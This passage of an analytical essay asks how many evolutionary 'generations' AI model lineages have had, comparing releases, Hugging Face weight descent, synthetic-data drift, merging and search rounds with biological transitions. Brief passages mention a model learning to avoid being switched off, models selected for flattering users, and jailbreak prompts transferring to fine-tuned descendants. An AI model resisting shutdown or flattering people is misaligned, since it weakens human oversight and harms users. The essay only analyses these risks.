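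The argument from borrowed adaptation is persuasive about abilities, but much weaker as an argument that AI has evolved to look after its own survival. A borrowed resistance gene is useful to a bacterium because the bacterium faces the same antibiotic as the gene's previous host. An AI model's circumstances are very different from those of the humans whose writing it learned from. A person has one body and dies once, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, pause them and restore them later. Selection for survival in an AI lineage would favour whatever got the model's parameters copied, a problem no human ancestor had to solve.

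A capable model might still use general knowledge from its training to work out how to get itself copied. But such planning by one system would not show that selection had given its lineage a lasting drive to survive.

Borrowing from human writing is also a poor substitute for the selection behind a major transition. AI agents can learn how to divide up a job from what people have written about teamwork, from employment contracts to military strategy. But the parts of a new kind of individual have to reproduce together, as mitochondria and the cells around them do. Learning about teamwork doesn't make an AI agent reproduce with its team, and a developer can still copy it into a different one.

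Borrowed genes have contributed to some large evolutionary changes, including the spread of plants onto land. They gave existing kinds of organism new abilities rather than joining separate organisms into one. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* draws a related distinction between transitions that change only how information is stored and passed on and those that also create a new, higher-level unit on which selection can act.

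Müller and colleagues see AI's growing complexity, the new ways developers combine models' parameters, and teams of agents that work as units as early signs of a major transition. They acknowledge that AI systems still depend on humans for their upkeep and that deployment rules limit open-ended evolution. Open Forum's article is more sceptical, because similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Adapters and model merges do change how AI systems pass on information, and can do so within very few generations. Whether a team of agents has become a new unit of selection depends on whether whole teams have been reproducing and competing, which can't be determined from what the agents learned from human text.

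## The view that generations are the wrong unit for AI

A new model's parameters usually start as random numbers, so its output is gibberish at first. By the end of training, it can write an essay or a working program. Nearly all of this improvement happens before the developer releases the model, so counting releases may measure the wrong process.

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes and the engineer Eric Drexler have each argued that AI development differs too much from biological evolution for one to be a good guide to the other. None of them discusses release counts, but if they are right, counting releases more carefully would not make the comparison more informative.

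### Learning within a lifetime

Pope was answering the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will at some point become far more capable in many fields at once, and that whatever made them behave well until then will stop working. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes one of its proponents, Nate Soares, who argued that people reached the moon without evolution first having to select for better rocket engineers over many generations.

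*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes that leap to the difference in speed between two processes. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern, in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains a fast inner one. In animals, the outer process is selection among genomes, which takes one step per generation, and the inner process is the learning each animal does during its life. Most of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and only a slight shift in the population's genes remains.

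Pope roughly estimates that one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution takes a single step, assuming two updates a second and a generation of 20 years. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The calculation treats one update in one brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's update probably counts for more, but nobody has measured either. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 100,000 for genes to match culture.

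Training an AI model resembles learning within a lifetime. To copy evolution, a developer would have to train millions of small models from scratch, keep the designs that did slightly better, delete everything the models had learned and start again. Pope points out that developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, and in one method the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. In evolution, where the inner loop is learning within a lifetime, Pope estimates the ratio at about a billion.

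Pope concedes that developers train each new leading model from scratch, which looks like the loss of learning when an animal dies. But each model also uses far more computing power than the last. If the increase were tenfold each time, all of a model's predecessors together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the model itself. Saving their learning would therefore help only a little, whereas human culture began to save learning that had previously been almost entirely lost with each generation.

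Critics objected that many animals also pass on information outside their genes, for example when parents teach their young. Pope replied that these channels already carry about as much as they can, so knowledge cannot accumulate through them over generations. This reply is plausible but hard to test, and it matters more for predicting sudden leaps in AI than for counting generations. For the count, it is enough that learning can change a population's behavior much faster than selection changes its genes.

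Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and returns today, 5,000 generations later. She finds contraceptives, ice cream and video games, none of which she planned for. Byrnes stipulates that the genes have not changed appreciably in that time, so everything new in the story comes from learning and culture rather than from 5,000 generations of genetic evolution.

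But Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete, because people have to pick out good ideas and keep building on them as well as pass them on quickly. Cultural progress therefore needs its own form of cumulative selection, even though the rounds of selection are not biological generations.

### Engineers in evolution's place

In an earlier essay, Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, asked which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person.) The answer was that hardly any of it does:

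| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running a model |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained model behaves |
| Evolution | Engineers writing the code, sometimes with an automated search over a few settings |

Byrnes gives a practical reason why engineers took over evolution's role. An automated search works well for something complicated but quick to test, such as a program that labels photographs, which a computer can run thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, but testing one properly can take weeks on a large computer. If each trial takes months, a search gets only dozens of bits of information from its results, far too few to design a new learning algorithm from scratch.

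By the same arithmetic, selection between releases could have contributed very little. Choosing the better of two models supplies at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of a thousand supplies about ten. Twenty releases, each the best of a thousand candidates, would supply at most 200 bits, compared with about 133 bits in the line that Dawkins's weasel program had to find. A large model has billions of parameters, so almost all of the information in them must have come from elsewhere, mainly the training data. A low release count is therefore good evidence that selection between releases did not build these models, but it does not show that they have adapted little.

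Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. AutoML-Zero comes closest to an exception, but it only rediscovered ideas that people already had. Drexler noted in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that AI systems increasingly help to design other models, produce their training data and evaluate them. Drexler regards this as a faster development process rather than a creature modifying itself, because the models are tools that developers create and discard along the way.

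Drexler's main argument is that selection acts on different things in AI development than in nature. In nature, whole organisms survive and reproduce or fail to. In AI development, the criteria for selection are something other than the system's own survival. Training favours parameters that reduce errors, and researchers favour designs that learn efficiently, training methods that reliably produce useful models, and data that lead to the behaviour they want.

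It can be unclear what counts as a single AI system. An AI product may start up dozens of specialised models for one task and shut them down afterwards. Many copies of a model may also share updates based on what each has encountered. Knowledge persists in both cases, but there may be no lasting individual whose generations can be counted.

Drexler also sees a fundamental difference between biological selection and the way models learn. An organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing further to its lineage. A model halfway through training may be useless, but training uses its errors to work out which way to adjust its parameters, so the next version starts with better ones. But mathematically, the two methods are more similar than this contrast suggests.

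### When mutation amounts to training

Most neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models, learn by gradient descent. The developer defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

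Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, compared this with a method that never calculates a gradient:

1. Start with a network and measure its loss.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter.
3. Measure the loss again. Keep the mutated network if the loss has not risen, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat.

If the mutations are very small, about half of them lower the loss. Each mutation moves the network partly along the steepest downhill direction and partly sideways. The test in step 3 removes the mutations that go uphill, but it is indifferent to sideways movement, which is as likely to go one way as the other. Over many independent runs the sideways movements cancel out and only the downhill movement is left:

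average change per round = −(σ / √(2π)) × ∇U / |∇U|

U is the loss, ∇U is its gradient, |∇U| is the gradient's steepness, and σ is the typical size of the mutation in each parameter. The minus sign means the average step is downhill. Dividing by the steepness makes this step equally long on steep and gentle slopes, which corresponds to clipped gradient descent, a common variant of gradient descent. The factor 1/√(2π) is about 0.4 because mutations that pass the test move the network downhill by about 0.8σ on average, but half of all mutations fail and leave it unchanged.

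Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a less strict test, which sometimes keeps a harmful mutation, but less often the more harmful it is. The average then follows ordinary gradient descent, in which steeper slopes produce longer steps.

They checked the result on small networks that had to learn a sine wave, the larger of which had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The average of 100 separate runs of mutation and selection was essentially identical to the network that gradient descent produced, though single runs varied around that average. Under the forgiving test, single runs were so noisy that they looked little like gradient descent, and the match appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs.

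This undercuts the idea that mutation and selection are a wholly different kind of process from training. It also suggests a conversion rate between the two, since Whitelam and colleagues had to match their speeds to compare them. In the main tests, ten rounds of mutation corresponded to one step of gradient descent. But they set that rate by choosing the size of the mutations. In another test, with larger mutations, one round corresponded to one step.

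So the rate applies only to a particular network, loss, mutation size and length of training step. The match also no longer holds when mutations are too large. In large networks, most of each mutation is wasted. With 7,489 parameters, the downhill part of a typical successful mutation is less than 1 per cent of its total length, and with a billion it is about one part in 40,000.

The result does not show that a training step is equal to a generation of bacteria or horses. Organisms live in populations, exchange genes and face changing conditions, which they partly create for one another. The proof concerns a single network that faces a fixed test and changes all its parameters at once. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those in which members of a population exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

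The Price equation separates the effect of selection from change between parent and successor, and mutation and gradient descent differ in which of these produces the improvement. In each round of mutation, an old network and a changed copy compete for one place, so the improvement comes from selection. In gradient descent, each version has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, and the improvement comes from the training program adjusting that successor in the right direction. The average improvement can be the same in both cases, so the result supports treating training as a form of adaptation but not as a long run of competition between models.

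### Selection without reproduction

Another challenge to using the generation as a unit comes from evolutionary theory. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that selection can change a population whose members never have offspring.

The simplest way for this to happen is sorting by persistence, in which things that last longer become more common than things that fall apart sooner. In one of their computer simulations, the environment produced two types of unit, A and B, at the same rate. Each B lasted 20 time steps and each A only 10, so B came to outnumber A.

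Papale and colleagues then let the A units alter their surroundings in a way that made more A units appear later. Biologists call this niche construction, and a beaver's dam is the standard example. Every so often the simulation wiped out all the units of both types, so no unit could be the parent of a later one. Only the changes to the surroundings remained. The A units soon became the majority even though they lasted half as long as the B units. When B units could also alter their surroundings, but half as effectively, the two types ended up about equally common.

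In a larger simulation with 100 compartments, only one compartment produced A units at the start. During a mass extinction, each unit had a 1 per cent chance of drifting into a neighbouring compartment instead of disappearing. A was more common than B overall after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced it after 35.

These simulations had no generations, yet selection clearly changed the population. Papale and colleagues say that selection needs "memory", meaning that the mix of types stays fairly stable over time. Memory can come from offspring resembling their parents or from lasting changes to the surroundings.

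AI development may have some memory of this second kind. Pope mentions that developers increasingly train new models on the output of existing ones. Text from a popular model could make later models more like it, even if nobody copied its parameters and its developer had withdrawn it long before. A count that followed only parameters from one model to the next would miss this influence.

But the simulations do not show that complicated adaptations can arise without generations. They included only two starting types and no new mutations, so selection changed only the proportions of the two. Papale and colleagues say that explaining new traits would require the population to be renewed repeatedly so that small variations could accumulate. That would mean counting rounds again, even if the rounds are not generations. They also suggest that compartments full of A-like molecules could have been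 forerunners of the first cells, but do not model how such compartments would begin to divide and reproduce.

### Improving is not the same as being copied

These arguments show that a model can adapt a great deal without many generations, but not that it has undergone the kind of selection behind a major transition. Selection can turn separate units into a larger whole only if some arrangements of units leave more copies than others because of how they reproduce. Training instead adjusts one set of parameters to do better on an objective the developer has chosen, and each version replaces the one before.

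In Pope's comparison, a person's brain may make 1.2 billion updates by the age of twenty. Those updates can turn a baby into an engineer, but they do not change the genes that the engineer passes on. Likewise, a training run does not amount to a history of models competing to be copied, however many steps it contains.

The distinction is less reassuring about dangerous behaviour. A model might learn during training to avoid being switched off because it scores better when it keeps running. Drexler accepts that trial-and-error learning, imitation of human goals and economic pressure could produce self-preserving behaviour, but he regards these as risks of particular designs that developers can address, rather than drives that come with intelligence.

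There is some competition to be copied among AI models. Drexler points out that developers select systems for pleasing people, sometimes in ways that harm those people. If a model's flattery attracts more users, its developer has a reason to keep it running and to make the next model similar. Boudry's claim that nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on how well it deceives anyone is therefore too strong. This selection takes place between models, not within training, and a developer can act on it only when choosing what to keep, copy or build next. The number of generations still matters for this kind of selection, and there have been few of them.

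## What counts as a generation in an AI lineage

The number of generations AI has had depends on what counts as a generation. A developer can release a new version of a model, start a model from an older one's parameters, train one model on another's output, or run a program that repeatedly rewrites software agents. Each process passes something from older systems to newer ones, but their speeds differ so much that the totals range from about ten to more than a million. A count is informative about selection only if, in each round, the systems differed, passed on their differences and left unequal numbers of successors, as the peppered moths did.

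### Releases

The easiest generation to count is the release generation, in which one publicly named model version follows another from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT line began on 11 June 2018, when the company's post *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* introduced the model now known as GPT-1. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of updates for programmers, lists GPT-5 under 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 under 3 September 2026. The newest version, GPT-6.2, came out in November 2026.

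OpenAI's GPT series has six major versions, GPT-1 to GPT-6. Including the versions with decimal numbers, up to GPT-6.2, raises the count to 17. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had new names but no new number, would bring it to 19.

Anthropic's Claude line is younger. The oldest entries in Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* are Claude 1.0 and 1.3, from 2023. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed less than three months later, on 1 September (KNTS, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*). The current model is Claude Fable 5.2.

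Google's Gemini line began in December 2023. Google dates the first Gemini 2.0 model to December 2024, 2.5 to March 2025, 3 to November 2025 and 3.1 to February 2026. Version 3.5 became generally available in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Releasebot's *Google Release Notes* show three Gemini 4 models in use by early December.

| Line | Major versions | All version numbers | Average gap between major versions |
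|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (since June 2018) | 6 | 17 | 20 months |
| Claude (since March 2023) | 5 | at least 15 | 10 months |
| Gemini (since December 2023) | 4 | 8 | about a year |

If every version number counts as a generation, "a dozen or two" is right for GPT and Claude but too high for Gemini. If only major versions count, it is two to six times too high for all three lines.

Counting every named model as a generation makes the time per generation much too short. OpenAI's changelog lists roughly fifty language models between May 2024 and early November 2026, excluding those that only handle speech, images or video, but most are siblings or offshoots of other models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions on the same day, at different prices, and describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 for programming tasks. The three versions of GPT-5.6 belong to one generation, as triplets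 do. The number of generations is the number of steps along a line of descent, and side branches don't add to it.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI lets programmers request ChatGPT's current model by the name "chat-latest", and it put five successive models behind that name between May and October 2026. On the other hand, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster in February 2026, it said the parameters had not changed.

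Releases have become much more frequent. The seven steps from GPT-1 to GPT-5, counted by version number, averaged about a year each. The eight steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 took 418 days, an average of 52 days each, with gaps ranging from 9 to 98 days. Even at that pace, a line would need about 143 years to reach a thousand releases.

Major versions show no such steady acceleration. The gaps between them were 8, 16, 33, 29 and 13 months in the GPT line and grew from four months to about a year in the Claude line, while Gemini has had a new major version roughly once a year. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from dividing improvements into more releases. A company that releases its improvements in five small updates instead of one big one adds four to the generation count without improving its models any further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that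 developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next, which would set a minimum generation time.

Release generations have variation, since each version differs from the last. Selection is harder to find. Developers decide which versions remain available. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement. The shutdown also covers models that customers made by further training GPT-5. Anthropic also retires models, but in *Model deprecations* it commits to keeping their parameters for the long term and hopes to make the models public again one day. A retired Claude model could therefore return, which no extinct animal has done.

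However, developers retire old models on a schedule, which involves little competition. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 whether or not it did better than GPT-5.1. Any competition between versions to have successors happens mainly before release, when a developer picks one candidate over others. Developers seldom publish how many candidates they had, so the release count shows how many times a developer could have selected but is a poor measure of how strictly it did.

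### Descent through parameters

A version number also does not show what a model inherited. A new model trained from scratch gets much of its predecessor's training data, code and methods, but none of what the predecessor learned. A developer can instead start from the old model's trained parameters, which is weight descent. A quirk that the old model picked up in training passes directly to the new one only through weight descent.

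Companies that keep their parameters private disclose little about a new model's parent, the earlier model it was trained from. OpenAI's changelog names the parent of some specialised models, such as the Codex versions and a pair of safety models built on its open gpt-oss models. The entries for main versions such as GPT-5.5 describe features and settings but name no parent. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, tend to disclose more. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that it trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, from the parameters of its earlier model V3.

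The best records of which models' weights descend from which come from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. People who upload a model there can tag it with the name of the model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public details of all 1.86 million models on the platform, treated each tag as a link between parent and child, and joined the links into family trees.

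Besides adapters and merged models, the offspring in the trees include fine-tuned models, which have had further training on new data, and quantised models, which store the parent's parameters less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware.

One of the smaller trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members across five generations. Thirteen of Granite's eighteen children were quantised copies, and none of these had children of their own. The other five were fine-tuned models. Only two of them had children, and one of those two has far more descendants than the other. Selection requires this kind of unequal reproduction, though chance and publicity can also produce it.

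Many trees are broad and shallow, with one popular model surrounded by its direct descendants, but some lines are nearly 40 generations deep. Each generation changes the parameters of the one before it. These lines have therefore taken more than twice as many steps as the whole GPT line has by version number, all within the life of a single website. A deep line doesn't necessarily reflect competition, though, because one person can create it by uploading a model after every training session.

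Laufer and colleagues also measured which traits children share with their parents:

- The licence, which sets what people may do with a model, changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs.
- The model's main task, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23 per cent.
- Children generally supported fewer languages than their parents, and the changes ran strongly towards English only.
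- The written description of a child was about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30 per cent of derived models had descriptions with wording that indicates automatic generation.

These would be enormous mutation rates in biology, but they measure changes to the labels and descriptions on each model's web page, not to its parameters. Laufer and colleagues used that text as a stand-in for the model's DNA. Someone can change the listed licence by editing a form, with no effect on what the model does.

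Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would have produced the reverse. If each child randomly changed one trait in ten, it would share 90 per cent of its traits with its parent but only about 81 per cent with a sibling, because both siblings would have changed. The children must therefore have changed in the same direction. For example, if twenty people each turn a multilingual model into an English one, the twenty results differ from their parent in the same way.

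Most licence changes also ran in one direction, generally from restrictive terms to looser ones, and sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the twenty most common licences that fitted 84 per cent of the changes. Random mutation followed by selection can produce a trend like this over many generations. Here the mutations themselves follow the trend, because the people making them want similar things. A family of models can therefore change a great deal in one generation with hardly any selection among its members.

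Other research shows that models do inherit through their parameters, so parentage is more than a label. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fine-tuned child keeps part of its parent's knowledge and alters or loses the rest. The paper uses this to test claims of parentage. A claim fails if the knowledge the child has kept and the knowledge it has lost do not together match the supposed parent's knowledge.

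In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) reconstructed family trees of models without looking at any parameters. A model that has trained on a set of examples gives them a higher probability, and its descendants inherit part of that increase. A child should therefore fit the same tasks as its parent plus one more. Ogawa and colleagues tested the idea on 25 small trees that they had built from three base models and seven tasks. When they used the original training examples as probes, their method picked the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in a tree of seven models.

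Tagging a model's parent on Hugging Face is optional and nobody checks the tags, so the recorded family trees contain gaps and errors. Related models also tend to share weaknesses. A prompt designed to break a base model's safeguards works better on its fine-tuned descendants than a prompt designed on an unrelated model.

Weight descent on Hugging Face thus meets all three conditions: models vary, pass on much of what they have learned, and some leave many more descendants than others. People still make every copy, so in Boudry and Friederich's terms these models are domesticated. But they have thousands of breeders with different aims, and no single developer decides which lines continue.

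### Learning from a parent's output

A model can inherit from another without sharing any of its parameters, because developers can train one model on text that another has written. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models generated over 98 per cent of the data for alignment, the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The tools of genetics fit this kind of inheritance very well.

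Gilestro treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability of appearing in its output. A child model gives each item the frequency it has in n samples drawn from the parent's output, so any item missing from the sample is lost. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, a standard tool of population genetics in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. Variants spread or disappear in it purely by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

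The useful measure of diversity is H, the chance that two items drawn at random from a model's output are different. Two draws from the child trace back to the same one of the n samples with probability 1/n, and then they must match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n, and after t generations:

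H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t

Suppose a model answers a question in ten equally likely ways, so that its initial diversity H_0 is 0.9, and each child learns from 200 samples. After 20 generations the expected diversity is 0.9 × 0.995²⁰, or about 0.81. After 200 generations it is 0.33. The expected diversity halves about every 138 generations.

With a million samples instead of 200, the first 20 generations would remove only about 0.002 per cent of the diversity. The number of generations matters here only relative to the sample size, just as drift in animals is faster in smaller populations. Twenty generations is therefore quite a lot for a model that learns from only twenty samples.

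Real models do not copy so exactly. Gilestro trained a network to draw handwritten digits, then trained a fresh copy only on the first one's drawings, and repeated this for each new generation. The drawings started with thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and within fifteen generations only one was left. This network was biased towards its most common drawings, so it lost rare ones faster than chance alone would explain. Two other kinds of network, which generated sequences, made predictions that were more spread out than their training data, and they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts.

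Developers can prevent the collapse by adding real data in each generation. In population genetics this corresponds to immigration from a large, unchanging population. If each child learns from n samples of its parent's output and m real samples, diversity settles at a fixed share of the real data's diversity H*:

H_eq = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. One real sample per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve about 95 per cent, whether those ten are a twentieth of a small training set or a hundred-thousandth of a large one. Conservation biologists have long used a similar rule, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from drifting too far from the rest of its species.

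The rule works less well for rare knowledge. A fact that appears once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000, so a developer who wants to keep it needs at least 10,000 real samples in every generation. Gilestro cites a similar result from ordinary training, in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, although the largest model saw twenty times as much data as the smallest. The digit-drawing network, which is biased towards common drawings, needed real data for about 10 per cent of its training set to keep all thirty kinds. That is twice the share that the exact model needed to keep 95 per cent of its diversity.

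Training a model on its parent's output produces a true generation, with inheritance and a good deal of random variation but no selection. Without selection, a line can go through a hundred generations and only lose what it inherited. It would start to adapt if developers scored the offspring and trained the next generation on output from the best. In practice, developers mix output from several models with human writing, and each release adds at most one such generation, so a leading line cannot have many more generations than releases.

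### More than one parent

When a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, the child has two or more parents, which makes its generation count ambiguous. If one parent is three steps from the base model and the other is eleven, the child is in the fourth generation by one route and the twelfth by the other, so its generation is best given as an average or a range.

In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) bred models this way under selection, starting with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, an open language model. In each generation they merged the models with the best scores and added the merged models to the pool. The best average score on three tests rose from 66.3 to 68.7 in two generations and then stopped rising. By then the leading models had become almost identical, which Hu and colleagues compare to inbreeding.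 A merge with a more distant relative brought the score to 69.1 in the third generation.

Gilestro ran a longer experiment with three lines of a small language model over six generations. Each child started with its parent's adapter, learned one new skill from a public dataset and practised the old ones. In one version, every line also had to merge with another line in each generation. Accuracy across the six skills rose to 0.65 and then fell to 0.27, whereas lines that never merged finished at about 0.80. Lines that merged with an ancestor from three generations back, rather than with a contemporary, finished at 0.66.

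No line in this experiment died out or had extra offspring, so the six generations involved inheritance but no selection. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the lowest-scoring line with a copy of the highest after each generation. Scores rose sooner but finished at nearly the same level as before. All three lines were going to learn the same six skills, so there were few lasting differences between them for selection to act on. Counting generations would not distinguish the two versions of the experiment, because both had six.

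### Search rounds and training steps

Automated searches come closer to the textbook picture. In each search round, a program makes variants of something, scores them and keeps some. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry classes as breeding, is a well-documented case. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built it and described the results in 2025.

The search began with a single coding agent, a language model plus the software that lets it read and edit files and run tests. In each round, the program picked a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent's failures on earlier tests guided a change to its own software. If the resulting agent ran and could still edit code, the program added it to the archive, even if it scored poorly.

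After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems called SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The scores improved far less when Zhang and colleagues made every round build on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive of mediocre agents.

A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round, which is close to the generation time of the laboratory bacteria. The 80 rounds produced fewer than 80 generations, because each round added at most one agent to a branching tree, and many of those agents were siblings or cousins. If the program had picked parents at random, the last agent would have been only about five generations from the first, on average. The program favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, which probably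 made the lines longer, but a line could reach the maximum of 80 generations only if every round added a child of the newest agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation, inheritance and selection, and is the clearest example here of cumulative selection. However, the software around the language model evolved while the model's parameters stayed the same, so the software's generations cannot simply be added to the model's.

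Counting training steps gives by far the largest number of generations. A training step is the small adjustment that gradient descent makes to a model's parameters after each batch of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of up to 3.2 million, which takes at least 94,000 steps. Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps for the largest of its Llama 3 models, released in 2024. If each step were a generation, that run would match nearly 500 years of bacterial growth in the laboratory.

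Training steps are not generations in the sense that matters for selection, because each version of the parameters has only one successor. The steps of successive models also cannot always be added together, because the count returns to zero when a developer starts a new model from random parameters.

The table gives the approximate number of generations along one line of descent, not the number of models in the whole family.

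| Level | Order of magnitude | Variation | Inheritance | Selection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 10 | Yes | Data, code and methods; parameters only sometimes | By the developer, mostly before release | Generations under breeder selection of unknown strength |
| Weight descent | 1 to 10, with a few lines near 40 | Yes, much of it in the same direction | Yes | By many separate users | Full generations, with no single breeder in control |
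| Training on model output | 10 at most; 15 in Gilestro's digit experiment | Yes, largely by chance | Yes, but rare items disappear | None unless someone adds it | Generations of drift |
| Merging | 1 to 10 in experiments | Yes, until the models grow alike | Yes, from several parents | Only if someone scores the offspring | Generations, but with no single number for each model |
| Search rounds | 10 to 100 | Yes | Yes, in the agent's software | By test scores that humans chose | Full generations and cumulative selection |
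| Training steps | 100,000 to 1 million per model | No competing versions | Yes | None | Not generations |

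## How many generations evolutionary transitions took

If training steps are not counted as generations, AI lineages have gone through about ten to a hundred generations. Figures for major transitions in biology run from a few dozen generations to hundreds of billions. The range is so wide mainly because "how long it took" can mean the number of generations before a transition began, up to its first step, or up to a complex new individual.

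The number of generations it took to evolve many-celled bodies differs greatly between the laboratory and nature. Yeast cells can evolve into simple clusters within a week of laboratory selection, but life had existed on Earth for about three billion years before the first animals appeared.

### The wait before a transition

Fossils give only a minimum age for eukaryotes, organisms with complex cells, because older remains may have been destroyed or may not have been found yet. Estimates from genes depend on assumptions about how fast DNA changes, so their ranges are wide.

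| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Oldest widely accepted signs of life | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Oldest widely accepted eukaryote fossils | 1.6 to 1.8 billion years ago |
| Common ancestor of living animals, estimated from genes | 650 to 850 million years ago |
| Oldest widely accepted animal fossils | 575 million years ago |

Life therefore went on for nearly two billion years before complex cells appeared in the fossil record. If a microbe divides once a day, that makes:

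2 × 10⁹ years × 365 divisions a year ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ generations

This is about 700 billion generations at one division a day, which is only a convenient guess. Bacteria in a laboratory flask divide six or seven times a day, while many wild microbes divide much more slowly. One division a month gives 24 billion generations, and one a year gives two billion. For the total to be only a few million, microbes would have had to divide once every several centuries on average. So the claim that such transitions took "millions of generations" is probably too low by a factor of about a hundred thousand, at least for complex cells.

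Against 700 billion, twenty releases of an AI model look like nothing. But most of that time may have been waiting, not building.

Suppose complex cells depended on one very unlikely event, such as one microbe taking in another and both surviving. If the chance of this happening somewhere on Earth is p per generation, the average wait for it is 1/p generations. That wait doesn't depend on how many generations the rest of the transition needed.

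A single wait also gives a poor estimate of p. When an event has a constant chance of happening, 95 per cent of waits fall between about 2.5 per cent and 370 per cent of the average. A wait of two billion years is therefore compatible with an average from 540 million to 79 billion years. There is also a selection effect, because people could only look back on a wait that had ended.

The number of times a transition happened is better evidence of how hard it was than the number of generations it took. All living eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, descend from a single origin. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* (Herron, Borin and colleagues, 2019) says that multicellularity has evolved dozens of times, including separately in animals, land plants, fungi, several groups of algae and two kinds of slime mould. Complex cells probably evolved less often, although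 other lineages of them may have died out without trace.

A lack of oxygen could also have caused a long wait. The atmosphere held almost none until about 2.4 billion years ago, and probably much less than today for most of the next 1.5 billion years. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen. Geologists still argue about how much the first animals required and whether its rise determined when they appeared.

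Alternatively, growing in clumps may have offered no advantage at first. Many small predators can swallow only prey within a narrow range of sizes, so an alga that grows in clumps may escape them. Before such predators existed, a clump would have had the disadvantages of being large, such as a poorer supply of nutrients to its inner cells, without this benefit. Billions of generations could pass in those conditions without any progress towards a multicellular body.

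Fossils suggest that simple multicellularity came early. Fossil filaments from northern China, about 1.63 billion years old, appear to be chains of eukaryotic cells. They are nearly as old as the oldest eukaryote fossils and a billion years older than the oldest animals.

### First steps in the laboratory

Biologists can count the generations to the first step directly, by growing single cells under conditions that favour clusters. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, did this with ten genetically identical populations of baker's yeast. Every day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then started the next day's culture from the bottom hundredth of the liquid. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so yeast that stuck together was more likely to get into the next tube. After a week, they replaced the 45-minute wait with a ten-second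 spin in a centrifuge.

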